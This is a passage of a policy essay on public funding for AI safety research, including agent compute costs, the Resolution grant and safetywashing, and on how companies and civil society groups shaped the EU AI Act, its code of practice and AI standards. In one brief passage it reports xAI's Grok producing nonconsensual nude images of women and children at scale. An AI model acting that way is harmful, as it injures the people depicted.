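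In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five large federal agencies and traced what happened afterwards to innovation and business productivity across the American economy. Their estimates for research outside defence imply returns of 140 to 210 percent.

These are good reasons to think that public research is often worth the money, but neither patents nor productivity is the right measure for AI safety. A useful safety result might be a test that anyone can copy for free, or a finding that leads a company to delay a profitable product. Azoulay's method carries over better. AISI could follow the Alignment Project proposals that narrowly won and narrowly lost. If most of the losing teams did the research anyway with other money, the grants added less than they appear to have. With only 101 proposals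 on the shortlist, the answer would be rough, but the data would cost very little to collect.

### What it costs when AI does some of the research

The medical studies describe laboratories where people did the thinking. At the leading AI companies, AI agents now do a growing share of it, and they are expensive to run. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main figures from OpenAI's report *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day, at the prices outside customers pay. Over 220 working days a year, that comes to $528,000.

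| Public grant or budget | Approximate sum | AI use it would buy at OpenAI's median rate |
|---|---|---|
| A one-year Canadian grant in the Alignment Project | $120,000 | 50 working days for one researcher |
| Average Alignment Project grant | $600,000 | 1.1 years for one researcher |
| Largest Alignment Project grant on offer in 2025 | $1.3 million | 2.5 years for one researcher |
| CAISI's 2026 budget | $10 million | One year for 19 researchers |

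None of these sums would leave anything for salaries, though some of the grants also come with computing power. Supplying all 600 technical safety researchers at this rate would cost about $317 million a year.

The true cost might be much lower. OpenAI pays only what it costs to run its own models, while outsiders pay the list price. If running them costs a quarter of the list price, OpenAI spends $132,000 on what would cost a university $528,000. A government could narrow that gap by negotiating a bulk discount or by running open models on its own computers. Also, not every safety researcher needs as much AI as someone building a new model. A philosopher working on what "acting as intended" means might need only a monthly subscription.

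The cost of computing could also be much higher. The median was only a little over $600 a day in mid-August, but use was growing fast, as Emberson reports in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The heaviest users reached $23,000 a day (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*), which would be about $5 million over a working year. Prices for a given level of ability tend to fall quickly, but so far OpenAI's researchers have responded by using more. A public funder that fixes a computing budget for three years will almost certainly get it wrong, so it would do better to review the amount every few months.

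Researchers could spend some of the money on AI agents. OpenAI estimated that, of the tasks people gave its agents that would take a person two to four hours, the agents finished 23 percent in March and 46 percent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. Part of the improvement may have come from researchers getting better at choosing which tasks to hand over. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40 percent of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents, which is a striking preference even though no one was actually losing colleagues.

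This lets the field absorb more money, because funders can now buy research labour without waiting for anyone to finish a doctorate. Safety researchers would buy too small a share of the world's computing power to push up its price, so Goolsbee's problem largely disappears for that spending. The bottleneck becomes people who can choose good questions and check the answers. OpenAI's researchers complained about their agents' judgement and about "AI slop". Checking is easier in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof, but no comparable program can confirm that a model will behave well after its release.

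### Resolution's $160 million

One private donor has already tried a large and fast increase. In July 2026 Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) announced $160 million for Resolution, a non-profit founded a month earlier. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet" (Pirate Wires, 2026). The grant is more than four times the value of the whole Alignment Project and would have paid for about 267 grants of that project's average size.

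Resolution wants to use AI to speed up alignment theory, along with small and medium-sized experiments. It expects either to find ways of aligning AI systems with more confidence or to learn why that is hard. The group thinks models have recently become good enough to make real progress on theory, where answers can be checked more reliably. It won't train large models of its own. It pays well more than universities and charities do, but it can't match the shares that AI companies give their staff.

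The grant's terms allow for limits on how much Resolution can spend well. Resolution gets a base of $108 million, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs. If each researcher cost $1 million a year, about half for AI and half for pay and overheads, the base would support 36 people for three years. A small part of the base is for grants to other groups, so Resolution can pass on some money it can't spend well itself.

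Governments could copy the conditional part. For example, a ministry could promise an institute a basic budget for five years and a further sum once it has filled its posts. This works only if the treasury lets the institute carry unspent money into the next year, because an agency that would otherwise lose the money has an incentive to rush into poor hires in the last quarter.

The speed would be harder to copy. The grant was confirmed six weeks after the opening conversation, while the Alignment Project took about half a year from its call for proposals to its awards. A private donor can back a person it trusts. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that where the foundation believes in a team, it wants to "bet big from the start". A minister who gave $160 million to a month-old organisation without a competition would rightly face questions about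 favouritism. It is also far too early to tell whether the grant was a good bet.

### Would the money pay for ordinary AI research under another name?

When money becomes available for a subject, researchers describe their existing work in that subject's terms. The problem is particularly bad in AI safety because more capable models score higher on many tests, including tests that are supposed to measure safety. Critics call it safetywashing when someone presents an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

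To measure how common this might be, Richard Ren, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) scored dozens of language models on general ability, then checked whether the models' results on safety tests followed the same order. They did on many tests, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular misconceptions. A company could raise its TruthfulQA score by training a bigger model, without doing any research on honesty.

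A funder can use the same check on proposals. If a team plans to show success on a test where larger models already do better, it should have to show an improvement among models of equal ability. The rule would exclude some worthwhile projects, since a model that understands instructions better is safer in some respects, but companies will usually pay for those projects anyway. Reviewers would also need more than the week that the Alignment Project allowed for its first round to apply the rule properly.

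### Would it speed up AI?

Critics most often cite the case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. Researchers with an interest in safety helped develop the method in 2017, and it later helped turn language models into products like ChatGPT. Paul Christiano, one of its inventors, has argued that companies would have found something similar before long and that the safety benefits justified developing it. Both claims are hard to prove because nobody can observe what would have happened if he had worked on something else.

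Even $100 million a year is tiny compared with what the companies spend on making AI more capable, so safety research funded at that level would noticeably advance capability only if it produced an unusually good idea. But *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) gives a reason to take the overlap seriously. In its economic model, an AI company divides its computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. Committing computing power to safety before anyone knows how well the research will work has little downside in most of the cases tested, but the downside is larger when the safety work also advances capability. This supports conditions like the one the National Science Foundation attached to its safety grants.

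### Would it replace private money?

Coefficient Giving's large donations can be an argument against public funding. If donors can give $160 million to one organisation, perhaps governments can spend taxpayers' money elsewhere. Resolution expects much more private money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who became rich when Anthropic sold shares to the public. Public funding might also lead donors to move to other causes and companies to cut their own safety teams.

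However, much of this private money depends on how well AI companies do. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asked fellow funders how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value or revenue within two years. One funder got an estimate of 10 percent from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but would have guessed higher. Chen suspects that several of the largest donors hold much of their wealth in AI. One reply was that such a fall might not matter, since safety funding would be worth less if AI stalled. That is partly true, but the models already in use would still need testing, and laboratories that had closed would take years to rebuild.

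Donors whose wealth comes from AI companies also have a stake in what safety researchers find. Even if these donors are sincere, public money is least likely to replace theirs where it pays for independent checks of the companies' safety claims.

### Can a government hire the people?

Public pay scales make it hard for a government institute to recruit. In 2025 AISI advertised technical posts at up to £145,000, which is high for a British official but low for an experienced researcher at an AI company. It also competes with charities such as Resolution, whose leader, Geoffrey Irving, used to be AISI's chief scientist. Universities have the same difficulty, and Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that society could lose the expertise it needs to govern what the companies build.

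As Frazier's title suggests, some people turn the companies down. They may want to publish freely or keep their independence, and AISI can offer them access to secret information and ministers who will listen. Higher pay would help recruit some others, and it is now cheap compared with the rest of the budget. Raising AISI's top advertised salary by half would cost about $97,000 a year, less than a fifth of the cost of the AI that OpenAI's median researcher uses. Governments unwilling to pay an official that much can give grants to outside organisations, which set their own salaries.

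### Would the results come too late?

Some sceptics accept everything else but object that public research is too slow. Some projects from the Alignment Project's 2025 call will run into 2028, and a new programme would first need a budget, which can easily take another year. The Rundown AI reported that METR, which evaluates AI systems, found Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times the historical rate, and judged that help from AI probably explained most of the acceleration. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI did not yet know how to let AI fully improve itself while keeping it aligned. If AI takes over most research within a year or two, it will do so before a doctoral student who starts now graduates.

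This is a strong argument against spending the whole increase on slow projects, but a weaker one against spending at all, because the same agents that speed up the companies could speed up safety research, if safety researchers can afford them. Gan's model also supports moving early. In its baseline version, shifting computing power early from customers to safety research cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial risk is lower. The exact figures depend on Gan's assumptions about how reliably computing power produces useful safety knowledge, and the sceptics doubt that it does so reliably.

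Since nobody knows how much time there is, a sensible government would divide the money between work that gets results quickly and work that takes years. Computing power for existing teams and extra staff at AISI or CAISI could produce results within months. Doctoral places and new university posts would help only if progress turned out slower than the companies expect, but in that case a shortage of experienced supervisors would still be there in 2030 and would be the main limit on the field.

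## Who is heard when AI laws are made, and what have civil society groups changed?

The case for participation funding rests on the assumptions that companies have much better access to lawmakers than civil society groups do, and that this access changes the laws. Public registers of lobbyists and meetings show this access reasonably well. Its effects are harder to establish, because nobody can observe how the same law would have turned out if different people had had access to lawmakers.

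### Money and meetings in Brussels

LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers the 173 companies and trade associations that each declare at least €1 million a year for lobbying the EU. The 23 from the tech industry declare €73 million between them, more than those in finance (€67 million) or energy (€52 million). Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*, puts the whole tech industry's lobbying spending at €151 million a year.

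Both sums cover all the companies' lobbying, not only on AI, and are based on lobbyists' own declarations. LobbyControl, a German campaign group, left out 16 entries because they looked implausibly high, and it suspects other companies of declaring too little.

Civil society groups have far less money. The European AI & Society Fund is giving 14 groups €1.8 million over two years (*€1.8 million to sustain 14 public interest organisations*). That is about €64,000 a year each, which might pay for one experienced employee. European Digital Rights, a network of digital rights groups, gets €120,000 for two years of monitoring the AI Act, bringing complaints and court cases, and campaigning on AI's environmental effects. Amazon alone declares €9 million a year for EU lobbying, ten times what the fund gives all 14 groups annually. The groups have other income, so the gap is smaller than this suggests,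 but they also spend much of their money on investigations and training rather than lobbying.

Companies also get more meetings. LobbyControl, citing the news service Table.Media, reports that in 2025 companies accounted for 40 percent of meetings with the commissioners' personal staff, business associations for 29 percent and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) for 16 percent. The NGO share had been 22 percent under the previous Commission. Only three NGOs are among the 20 organisations with the most Commission meetings, according to Transparency International EU's *New data, more corporate access*.

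Those figures cover all subjects. In the first half of 2025, big tech companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with members of the European Parliament, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. AI came up in 58 of the 146 Commission meetings, according to AppleInsider's *Apple spent more than ever lobbying politicians in the EU in 2025*.

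Other widely quoted figures compare American companies with European ones, so they don't show how much access civil society groups have. *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026) reports a Financial Times count of 302 meetings for Google since the 2024 European elections, more than for any European company. *American tech lobby spends more in Brussels than any individual EU firm* (Kitson, 2026) gives an average of 5.5 Commission meetings per registered American company and 2.4 per European one. OpenAI and Anthropic were among the most frequent American visitors.

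### Money in Washington

American disclosures are just as rough. Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimates that Washington lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. The figure leaves out companies' own lobbyists, as well as messaging advice from anyone not registered to lobby for that client. But it includes the whole fee when a client hired a firm to lobby on AI and other subjects together, and it counts robotics and self-driving cars as AI.

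The newer AI developers still spend less on lobbying than the older tech companies, but they are catching up. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic nearly tripled its federal lobbying spending to $3.53 million, OpenAI nearly doubled its own to $2.22 million, and Google spent about $6.5 million (Digi.no, *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*). By the second quarter, Anthropic was spending more than the chip maker Nvidia (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington*). Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*).

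Election spending is much larger. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million that AI developers, their executives and investors gave before the 2026 midterm elections. The money went to super PACs, which may spend unlimited sums on elections, and to groups that don't disclose their donors. The total is about 18 times CAISI's 2026 budget.

The donors were on different sides, though. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz fund Leading the Future, which opposes state AI laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safety rules. Participation funding could do little to counter either group, since American charities may not campaign for or against candidates.

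### Does access change the rules?

The best-known study of this question is *A Bias Towards Business?* by Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006), which covers 40 rules from four American federal agencies that deal with labour and transport. American agencies usually publish a proposed rule, invite comments and then issue a final version. The Yackees and their coders read about 1,700 comments and recorded whether each writer wanted more or less regulation than the agency had proposed. They then checked whether the final rule had moved towards more regulation or less.

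Businesses wrote 57 percent of the comments and public interest groups 6 percent. The final rules tended to move in the direction business commenters wanted, and more so when businesses made up a larger share of commenters. Comments from other groups had no such measurable effect.

This is good evidence that agencies responded to something about the business comments, but several things could explain it. Businesses may have sent better evidence. An agency that expected complaints from industry could also have proposed a stricter rule than it wanted, to leave room to give way. The study covered routine rules that attracted few comments, so its result may not apply to a famous law such as the AI Act. It is much more likely to apply to the technical guidance that follows such a law.

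By contrast, *Interest Group Success in the European Union* (Andreas Dür, Patrick Bernhagen and David Marshall, 2015) found that business did worse than citizen groups across 70 legislative proposals from 2008 to 2010, mainly because business was defending existing rules that the Commission and Parliament wanted to tighten. Business did better when a proposal caused little conflict. Since 2024 the Commission has wanted to loosen many rules, so citizen groups now often defend existing law.

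Counting meetings has a similar problem, because lobbyists choose whom to meet. The centre-right European People's Party gets 35.6 percent of the meetings that American companies have with members of the European Parliament, according to The Parliament Magazine's *5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels*. The party is the largest group and holds important committee seats, but big tech companies meet the Socialists and Democrats, also a large group, much less often. A researcher at Transparency International suggests that the companies prefer politicians who already want less regulation.

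If a member would have voted for looser AI rules anyway, twenty meetings with Google didn't change that vote, but they may still matter. In 2006, the political scientists Richard Hall and Alan Deardorff described lobbying as a subsidy to politicians who already agree with the lobbyist. Free research and ready-made amendments let these politicians do more for the cause. Participation funding would offer similar support to civil society groups and the politicians who share their aims.

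A better way to look for influence is to compare what groups asked for with the law's text before and after they asked, then check who else wanted the same changes.

### The AI Act

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Companies, governments, data protection authorities and a coalition of about 150 civil society groups tried to change it during nearly three years of negotiation. The groups made most of their requests in a joint statement in November 2021. In September 2023 they added another, asking lawmakers not to let companies decide for themselves that a product isn't high-risk.

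| Subject | What the groups wanted | Commission's proposal, 2021 | Final law, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights impact assessment | A duty for everyone who uses a high-risk system | No duty | A duty for public bodies, private providers of public services, and some banks and insurers |
| Live facial recognition in public places | A complete ban | A ban for police, with three exceptions | A ban for police, with three exceptions and more safeguards |
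| Emotion recognition | A ban | Mostly a duty to tell people about it | A ban at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons |
| Access for disabled people | A legal requirement | Voluntary codes | A legal requirement for high-risk systems |
| National security | No general exemption | An exemption for military systems only | An exemption for military, defence and national security uses |
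| Companies' power to exempt a product from the high-risk rules | None | None | Allowed if the risk is low, but not for systems that profile people |

The Commission proposed putting most duties on the companies that make AI systems. Civil society groups argued that organisations using the systems should have duties too, because the same system can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another. In June 2023 Parliament adopted a broad requirement for these organisations to do impact assessments, which governments narrowed in the final negotiations. An assessment has to describe how an organisation will use an AI system, whom it could harm, who will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong. A city council that uses AI to decide who gets benefits will have to do one, but an ordinary private employer that uses it to screen job applicants won't.

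The groups probably helped bring this about, since they asked early and for something specific. But members of parliament had other reasons to want it. EU data protection law already required a similar assessment for risky uses of personal data. The Dutch government had also resigned in January 2021 after the tax authority, partly using an algorithm, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud.

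The campaign against facial recognition got furthest in Parliament, which voted in June 2023 to ban live use in public places outright. Europe's data protection authorities had called for a ban two years earlier, so the groups had powerful allies. The groups lost most of the ban that December. Interior ministries wanted the police to be able to search for missing people, terrorists and suspects in serious crimes, and exceptions for these searches returned. The new safeguards include an impact assessment and registration in an EU database.

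Governments also widened the exemption for national security, and France was among those that pushed hardest for it. The groups' main opponents on policing and security were therefore states rather than companies. More money might have helped the groups argue their case, but a budget closer to the tech industry's would not have removed the ministries' objections.

Companies had more influence over the rule that lets makers exempt their own products from the high-risk category. Under the 2021 proposal, any AI system for a listed purpose, such as hiring, was high-risk. Industry argued that this would catch trivial tools, such as one that only puts job applications into a standard format. Lawmakers agreed to exempt systems that pose no significant risk and let the maker decide whether a system qualifies. Civil society groups asked lawmakers to drop the exemption but got limits on it instead.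 A maker has to register an exempt system and can't exempt one that profiles people.

Accessibility is perhaps the clearest success. Disability organisations asked for a legal requirement where the original proposal had only voluntary codes, and few others campaigned on the subject. The request was also fairly easy to grant, because the EU already had accessibility laws for websites and many products, and lawmakers only had to apply them to high-risk AI.

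The European AI & Society Fund credits its grantees with "significantly strengthening" people's rights in recent AI regulation. The fund has an interest in believing this, but the table partly supports the claim. The groups had the most success when they proposed something new and affordable, and the least when governments wanted to keep their own powers.

### The code of practice

Makers of general-purpose AI models, such as the models behind chatbots, have separate duties under the Act. The code of practice, published in July 2025, describes how they can meet these duties. Independent experts, most of them academics, led the drafting. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations signed up to take part, and an early consultation drew almost 430 submissions, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. ITU concludes that the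 submissions shaped the text, but their number is not evidence that anyone acted on them.

The model makers also had their own workshops with the experts in charge. In April 2025 LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, complained that these workshops gave companies privileged access. Most other participants could only send written comments and post questions in large online meetings.

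There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, since only the developers know in detail how they test their models, and the voluntary code achieves little if none of them sign. But in a small meeting, companies can explain why a requirement is impractical and answer follow-up questions, while critics only see the change in the next draft and have to guess what was said. The organisers could have reduced this advantage by publishing minutes and inviting a few outside specialists.

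In the first draft of the text, from November 2024, developers of the most advanced models had to assess six kinds of risk, including large-scale discrimination. By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination was on a list of risks that companies could choose to consider. Civil society groups protested, as did several members of parliament who had negotiated the Act, and Reporters Without Borders left the process.

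The final code has four compulsory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over AI; and harmful manipulation. Discrimination isn't among them, but a developer looking for further risks must now consider risks to fundamental rights. This requirement is stronger than the optional list but weaker than the first draft.

Lobbying by the developers may explain the retreat, but so may the Act's definition of a "systemic" risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A crude model can also discriminate, for example by rejecting applicants because of their names. The American government added to the pressure with a letter against the code in April 2025. Still, the developers didn't get everything they wanted. Meta refused to sign, and Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

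### The Digital Omnibus

Kroet reported that in late October 2025 the Commission said it wasn't considering a pause in the AI Act. Three weeks later, in November, it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law that included a delay of up to 16 months to the Act's rules for high-risk systems. The part of the package that amends the Act took effect on 27 July 2026.

The Commission had prepared the package partly through five workshops called "reality checks". LobbyControl counts 114 companies and nine civil society groups among the 138 participants. Officials who want to know how much paperwork the rules cause should ask companies, which have to apply them. But the people the rules protect also have experience of how the rules work, and they were barely represented.

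Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl then compared the proposals with what tech companies had asked for and found many similarities (Business and Human Rights Centre, *'Digital Omnibus' reflects key lobbying messaging from large tech companies*, 2026). The similarities make it more plausible that the companies influenced the proposals, but they don't prove it, because the companies and the Commission could have drawn on the same ideas. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had criticised the AI Act in an official report on competitiveness in September 2024. Dozens of European companies, including Airbus and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year pause in July 2025. The technical standards that companies needed were also late. Meta thought the package "falls significantly short" and wanted a complete overhaul of EU digital rules.

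Civil society groups called the package "the biggest rollback of digital fundamental rights in EU history" and asked lawmakers not to change the AI Act. Lawmakers rejected this main request and approved the delay, which also postponed the impact assessments that the groups had won in 2024.

Civil society groups did better on smaller points. The Commission had wanted to drop the register of products that companies exempt from the high-risk rules, but lawmakers kept it. Lawmakers also replaced a flexible timetable, which depended on when standards were ready, with fixed dates. Governments wanted fixed dates as well, because companies find them easier to plan for.

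Lawmakers also added a ban on AI systems that create fake nude images of people without their consent. Women's and children's rights groups had campaigned for this, but public anger probably did more. In January 2026, xAI's chatbot Grok was producing such images of women and children on a huge scale, and few politicians wanted to defend it.

Groups therefore need money to defend a law after it has passed, as well as to shape it. In its briefing *Standing up for safeguards*, the European AI & Society Fund asks donors to pay for both an immediate response and longer-term work, since the immediate response tends to use up money for the longer-term work. By contrast, a company with a permanent Brussels office can move its lobbyists to a new proposal the next day.

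### Treaties, bills and pledges elsewhere

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Civil society groups had observer status in the negotiations, but from early 2023 a drafting group open only to governments did the detailed work, reportedly because the United States wanted this. The civil society groups asked for the treaty to bind companies as well as public bodies and to have no general exemption for national security.

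They lost on both points. An early draft had covered both public and private bodies. In the final treaty, each country may choose whether to apply the main duties to companies or to deal with the risks by "other appropriate measures", and it doesn't have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. Being excluded from the drafting probably weakened their influence, but the wish to have the United States sign, which it did, may be enough to explain the result.

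Brazil is a more encouraging case. Civil society groups there campaigned against an early AI bill that relied largely on companies regulating themselves. CIVICUS's *Advocating for AI Accountability and Governance* credits them with helping to replace it with a much more detailed bill, which follows the EU in setting stricter rules for riskier systems. CIVICUS is itself an alliance of such groups, though, and a Senate-appointed commission of lawyers wrote much of the new text. Congress is still considering the bill, and companies are pressing for changes.

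Outsiders can sometimes influence a draft bill once they see it. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in the US Congress. Safety groups found it weaker than the main AI bill already in Congress. Outside evaluators wouldn't have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. The Next Web reported that Anthropic conceded the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

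This was a fast result for very little money, but it depended on a leak and on a company that presents itself as careful about safety and so has a reputation to protect. Anthropic promised to change only one part of a draft, and the groups' other objections remained. A rule requiring companies to disclose the bills they give to lawmakers would help critics more reliably than leaks do.

Voluntary agreements can bypass civil society. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to warn one another of serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. One safety group said the text was too weak. A stricter text might have had fewer signatories, and the United States, China, Google and Meta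 did not sign even this one.

Civil society groups invited to international meetings may also get little access to the leaders who attend. The AI summit in India in February 2026 included events for civil society, but the organisers excluded its representatives on the day heads of government and senior executives attended, according to Global Network Initiative's *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*.

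### How many governments make room for civil society?

The *Global Index on Responsible AI 2026* (Adams, Adeleke and colleagues, 2026) covers 135 countries from November 2023 to September 2025. It found evidence of a national AI policy or equivalent in 73 of them. Governments consulted civil society groups while drafting 37 of these policies, about half. Only 25 policies provide for the groups to take part or monitor progress afterwards.

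The researchers also looked for arrangements that operate in practice, such as seats on an advisory body or a role in auditing the government's own use of AI. They report finding these in 36 countries in their summary and 40 in the main text, without explaining the difference. By either count, they found none in more than two-thirds of the countries.

These numbers are counts of arrangements, not measures of how well they work. Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) explain in *Global Index on Responsible AI*, their account of the method, that researchers rely on public documents and don't measure effectiveness. A committee that meets once a year and changes nothing is counted, while regular private conversations between a minister and a consumer group may not be. The index gives some credit to policies that address the resources groups need to take part, which is the closest it comes to measuring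 participation funding.

A country's overall rank is an even poorer guide, because the indicator for government arrangements makes up a tenth of one of five equally weighted parts, or 2 percent of the total score. Singapore ranks 40th with 45 out of 100, although it scores only 3 for civil society engagement as a whole. South Africa scores 44 for civil society engagement but ranks 77th.

Many civil society groups wouldn't be ready to help shape AI laws if a government invited them to. In the CIVICUS survey, only 17 percent of organisations were trying to influence how people develop, use or regulate AI. About a third wanted to but weren't, and nearly half did no such work. Respondents blamed a lack of money and of staff who understand the technology. The two problems are connected, because groups need money to hire specialists.

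Money would not solve every problem the respondents described. Forty-five percent said organisations using AI don't disclose when and how they use it. Some feared their government would punish them for asking. A Nigerian respondent said the country has too few people who can audit an AI system, so a grant there might only move an expert from one group to another unless it also paid for training.

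### What do the companies say?

Companies argue that lawmakers need their knowledge to write good rules. Someone who has never trained a large model may demand a test that doesn't exist, or a very expensive one that finds nothing. The code of practice would probably have been worse if its drafters had never spoken to developers.

This is a reason to consult companies, but not to consult so few others. A developer knows best what a test costs, but a disability organisation knows more about what happens when a hiring system rejects someone because of a speech impairment. Developers also mix factual claims with their preferences. When a company calls a requirement unworkable, officials need someone else who can tell whether it is impossible or merely expensive. Government testers such as Britain's AI Security Institute can sometimes do this, and civil society groups with their own engineers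 could too.

A second reply is that the industry doesn't lobby as a single group. The Recording Industry Association of America, which wants stronger copyright protection against AI developers, paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government. Its chairman thinks the White House has moved toward the association's position. Anthropic and the president of OpenAI have funded opposing sides in elections, and large American companies and the European companies that buy their models want different things.

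Frank Baumgartner and colleagues found something similar in *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), which followed 98 issues in Washington. The better-funded side won only slightly more often than chance, partly because large companies often opposed each other and partly because most lobbying aimed to change existing policy, which is hard for anyone. But existing policy reflects earlier lobbying, so groups that gained an advantage in the past can keep it even when the two sides are now evenly matched.

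Rivalry between companies protects the public only when some company wants what the public wants. Record labels will defend musicians because they make money from them, but no large company makes money from job applicants whom an AI system has wrongly rejected. Likewise, no large company had a financial reason to support the civil society groups' requests on accessibility and impact assessments in the AI Act, and without those requests lawmakers might have heard very little on either subject.

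Companies also point out that they sometimes ask for stricter rules. Anthropic supported California's 2025 law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, while many other tech companies opposed it. The law mostly exempts smaller rivals, so Anthropic's support shouldn't be dismissed as the attempt to burden them that Stigler's theory might suggest. But Anthropic's leaked bill shows that a company can want regulation and still want weaker enforcement than safety groups do. Lawmakers who hear only from companies may never hear about a version of a law that no company proposed.

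## Who writes the technical standards for AI?

After lawmakers have agreed on a text, private standards bodies fill in much of the detail. The EU's AI Act requires the maker of a high-risk system to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights until the remaining risk is "acceptable", but it doesn't specify how much risk that is. A company that sells software for screening job applicants, for example, needs to know which tests to run, on whose data, and what counts as a pass. Harmonised standards are meant to settle such questions. The makers of most high-risk systems also assess their own compliance, so no outsider checks how they applied the standard before the product goes on sale.

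A company may prove compliance in another way, but most will probably follow the standard because it is easier and legally safer. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice held that harmonised standards are part of EU law, although private organisations write them. The EU has relied on them since 1985 for products such as toys and medical devices. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) cites two academics in Paris, Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, who observe that the AI Act is the first law to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights. It is harder to test whether a hiring system treats people fairly than whether a toy catches fire.

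### Where can a civil society group speak, and where can it vote?

In 2023, the European Commission asked the standards organisations CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, including risk management, human oversight and cybersecurity. Their joint AI committee, JTC 21, divides the work among five working groups. A draft often begins with an open call for contributions. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part in standards work for years, explained that a company with an internal policy on the subject can submit it and so set the starting point for the draft.

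In a working group, people speak for themselves or their employers and try to reach consensus. Countries vote later. An officer on one national committee estimated that about twenty people follow the work and at most five write the text, so one well-prepared person from a civil society group can have a lot of influence in the working group.

| Step | Who decides | What a civil society group can do |
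|---|---|---|
| Request | European Commission | Give advice beforehand, if the EU funds it for standards work |
| Drafting | Experts in a working group, by consensus | Speak and propose text, if it has a seat |
| Committee decisions | National delegations | Speak, but vote only as part of a delegation |
| Public enquiry | National standards bodies | Send comments |
| Final vote (CEN and CENELEC may skip it for now) | National standards bodies | Try to influence its own national body |
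| Citation in the Official Journal | European Commission | No formal role |
| Objection after citation | European Commission, if Parliament or a member state objects | Persuade one of them to object |

Each national standards body has a "mirror committee" that agrees on the country's position. Civil society has few members there too, with 4 percent of the French committee, by Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and two of the 89 members in Britain, which still takes part in European standards work. A multinational can join the national body in every country where it has a branch. One expert had watched people from seven countries back the same view, then realised that "they all have the same line manager". Insiders said that some companies also hire consultants to speak for them in countries where they have no branch.

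Microsoft employees regularly head at least three national delegations. A head of delegation has to present the position the national committee agreed, so this doesn't give Microsoft three votes. But the head can argue for that position with more or less conviction, and will usually have been influential in forming it.

Much of the text also comes from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. More than a third of the standards JTC 21 was developing in late 2024 closely resembled international ones. Corporate Europe Observatory could identify an editor for seven of the international standards, and six of these editors were company representatives. A civil society group with a seat in JTC 21 doesn't automatically get one in the international committee. Camille Dornier, who followed the work for the European consumer organisation BEUC, said taking part in both would double the resources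 a group needs.

### Who sits on the committee?

CEN and CENELEC publish no list of participants. The European Commission defended the process in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) by pointing out that the standards bodies' code of conduct includes transparency. The code also restricts what participants may reveal about who else attended.

Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who claimed to work on JTC 21 or whom others described as doing so. Of these, 54 worked for corporations and 24 for consultancies, together 55 percent of the total. Another 23 came from universities and think tanks and 13 from civil society groups, leaving 29 others. More than half of the corporate representatives worked for European companies, though most of those companies had only one person on the list. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei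 had four each.

The campaigners could not confirm every membership, and their list is incomplete. The Commission told them that more than 200 experts were involved, and ITU later put the number above 300. The campaigners' count may overstate the share of consultants, who have more reason than civil servants to advertise such work on LinkedIn. The campaigners themselves saw no reason to think that some kinds of member would be easier to find than others.

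The only official figure puts industry in the minority. After a JTC 21 task group sent members a questionnaire in March 2025, the European Commission reported to the European Ombudsman that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. A year earlier, the Commission had acknowledged that industry was still in the majority.

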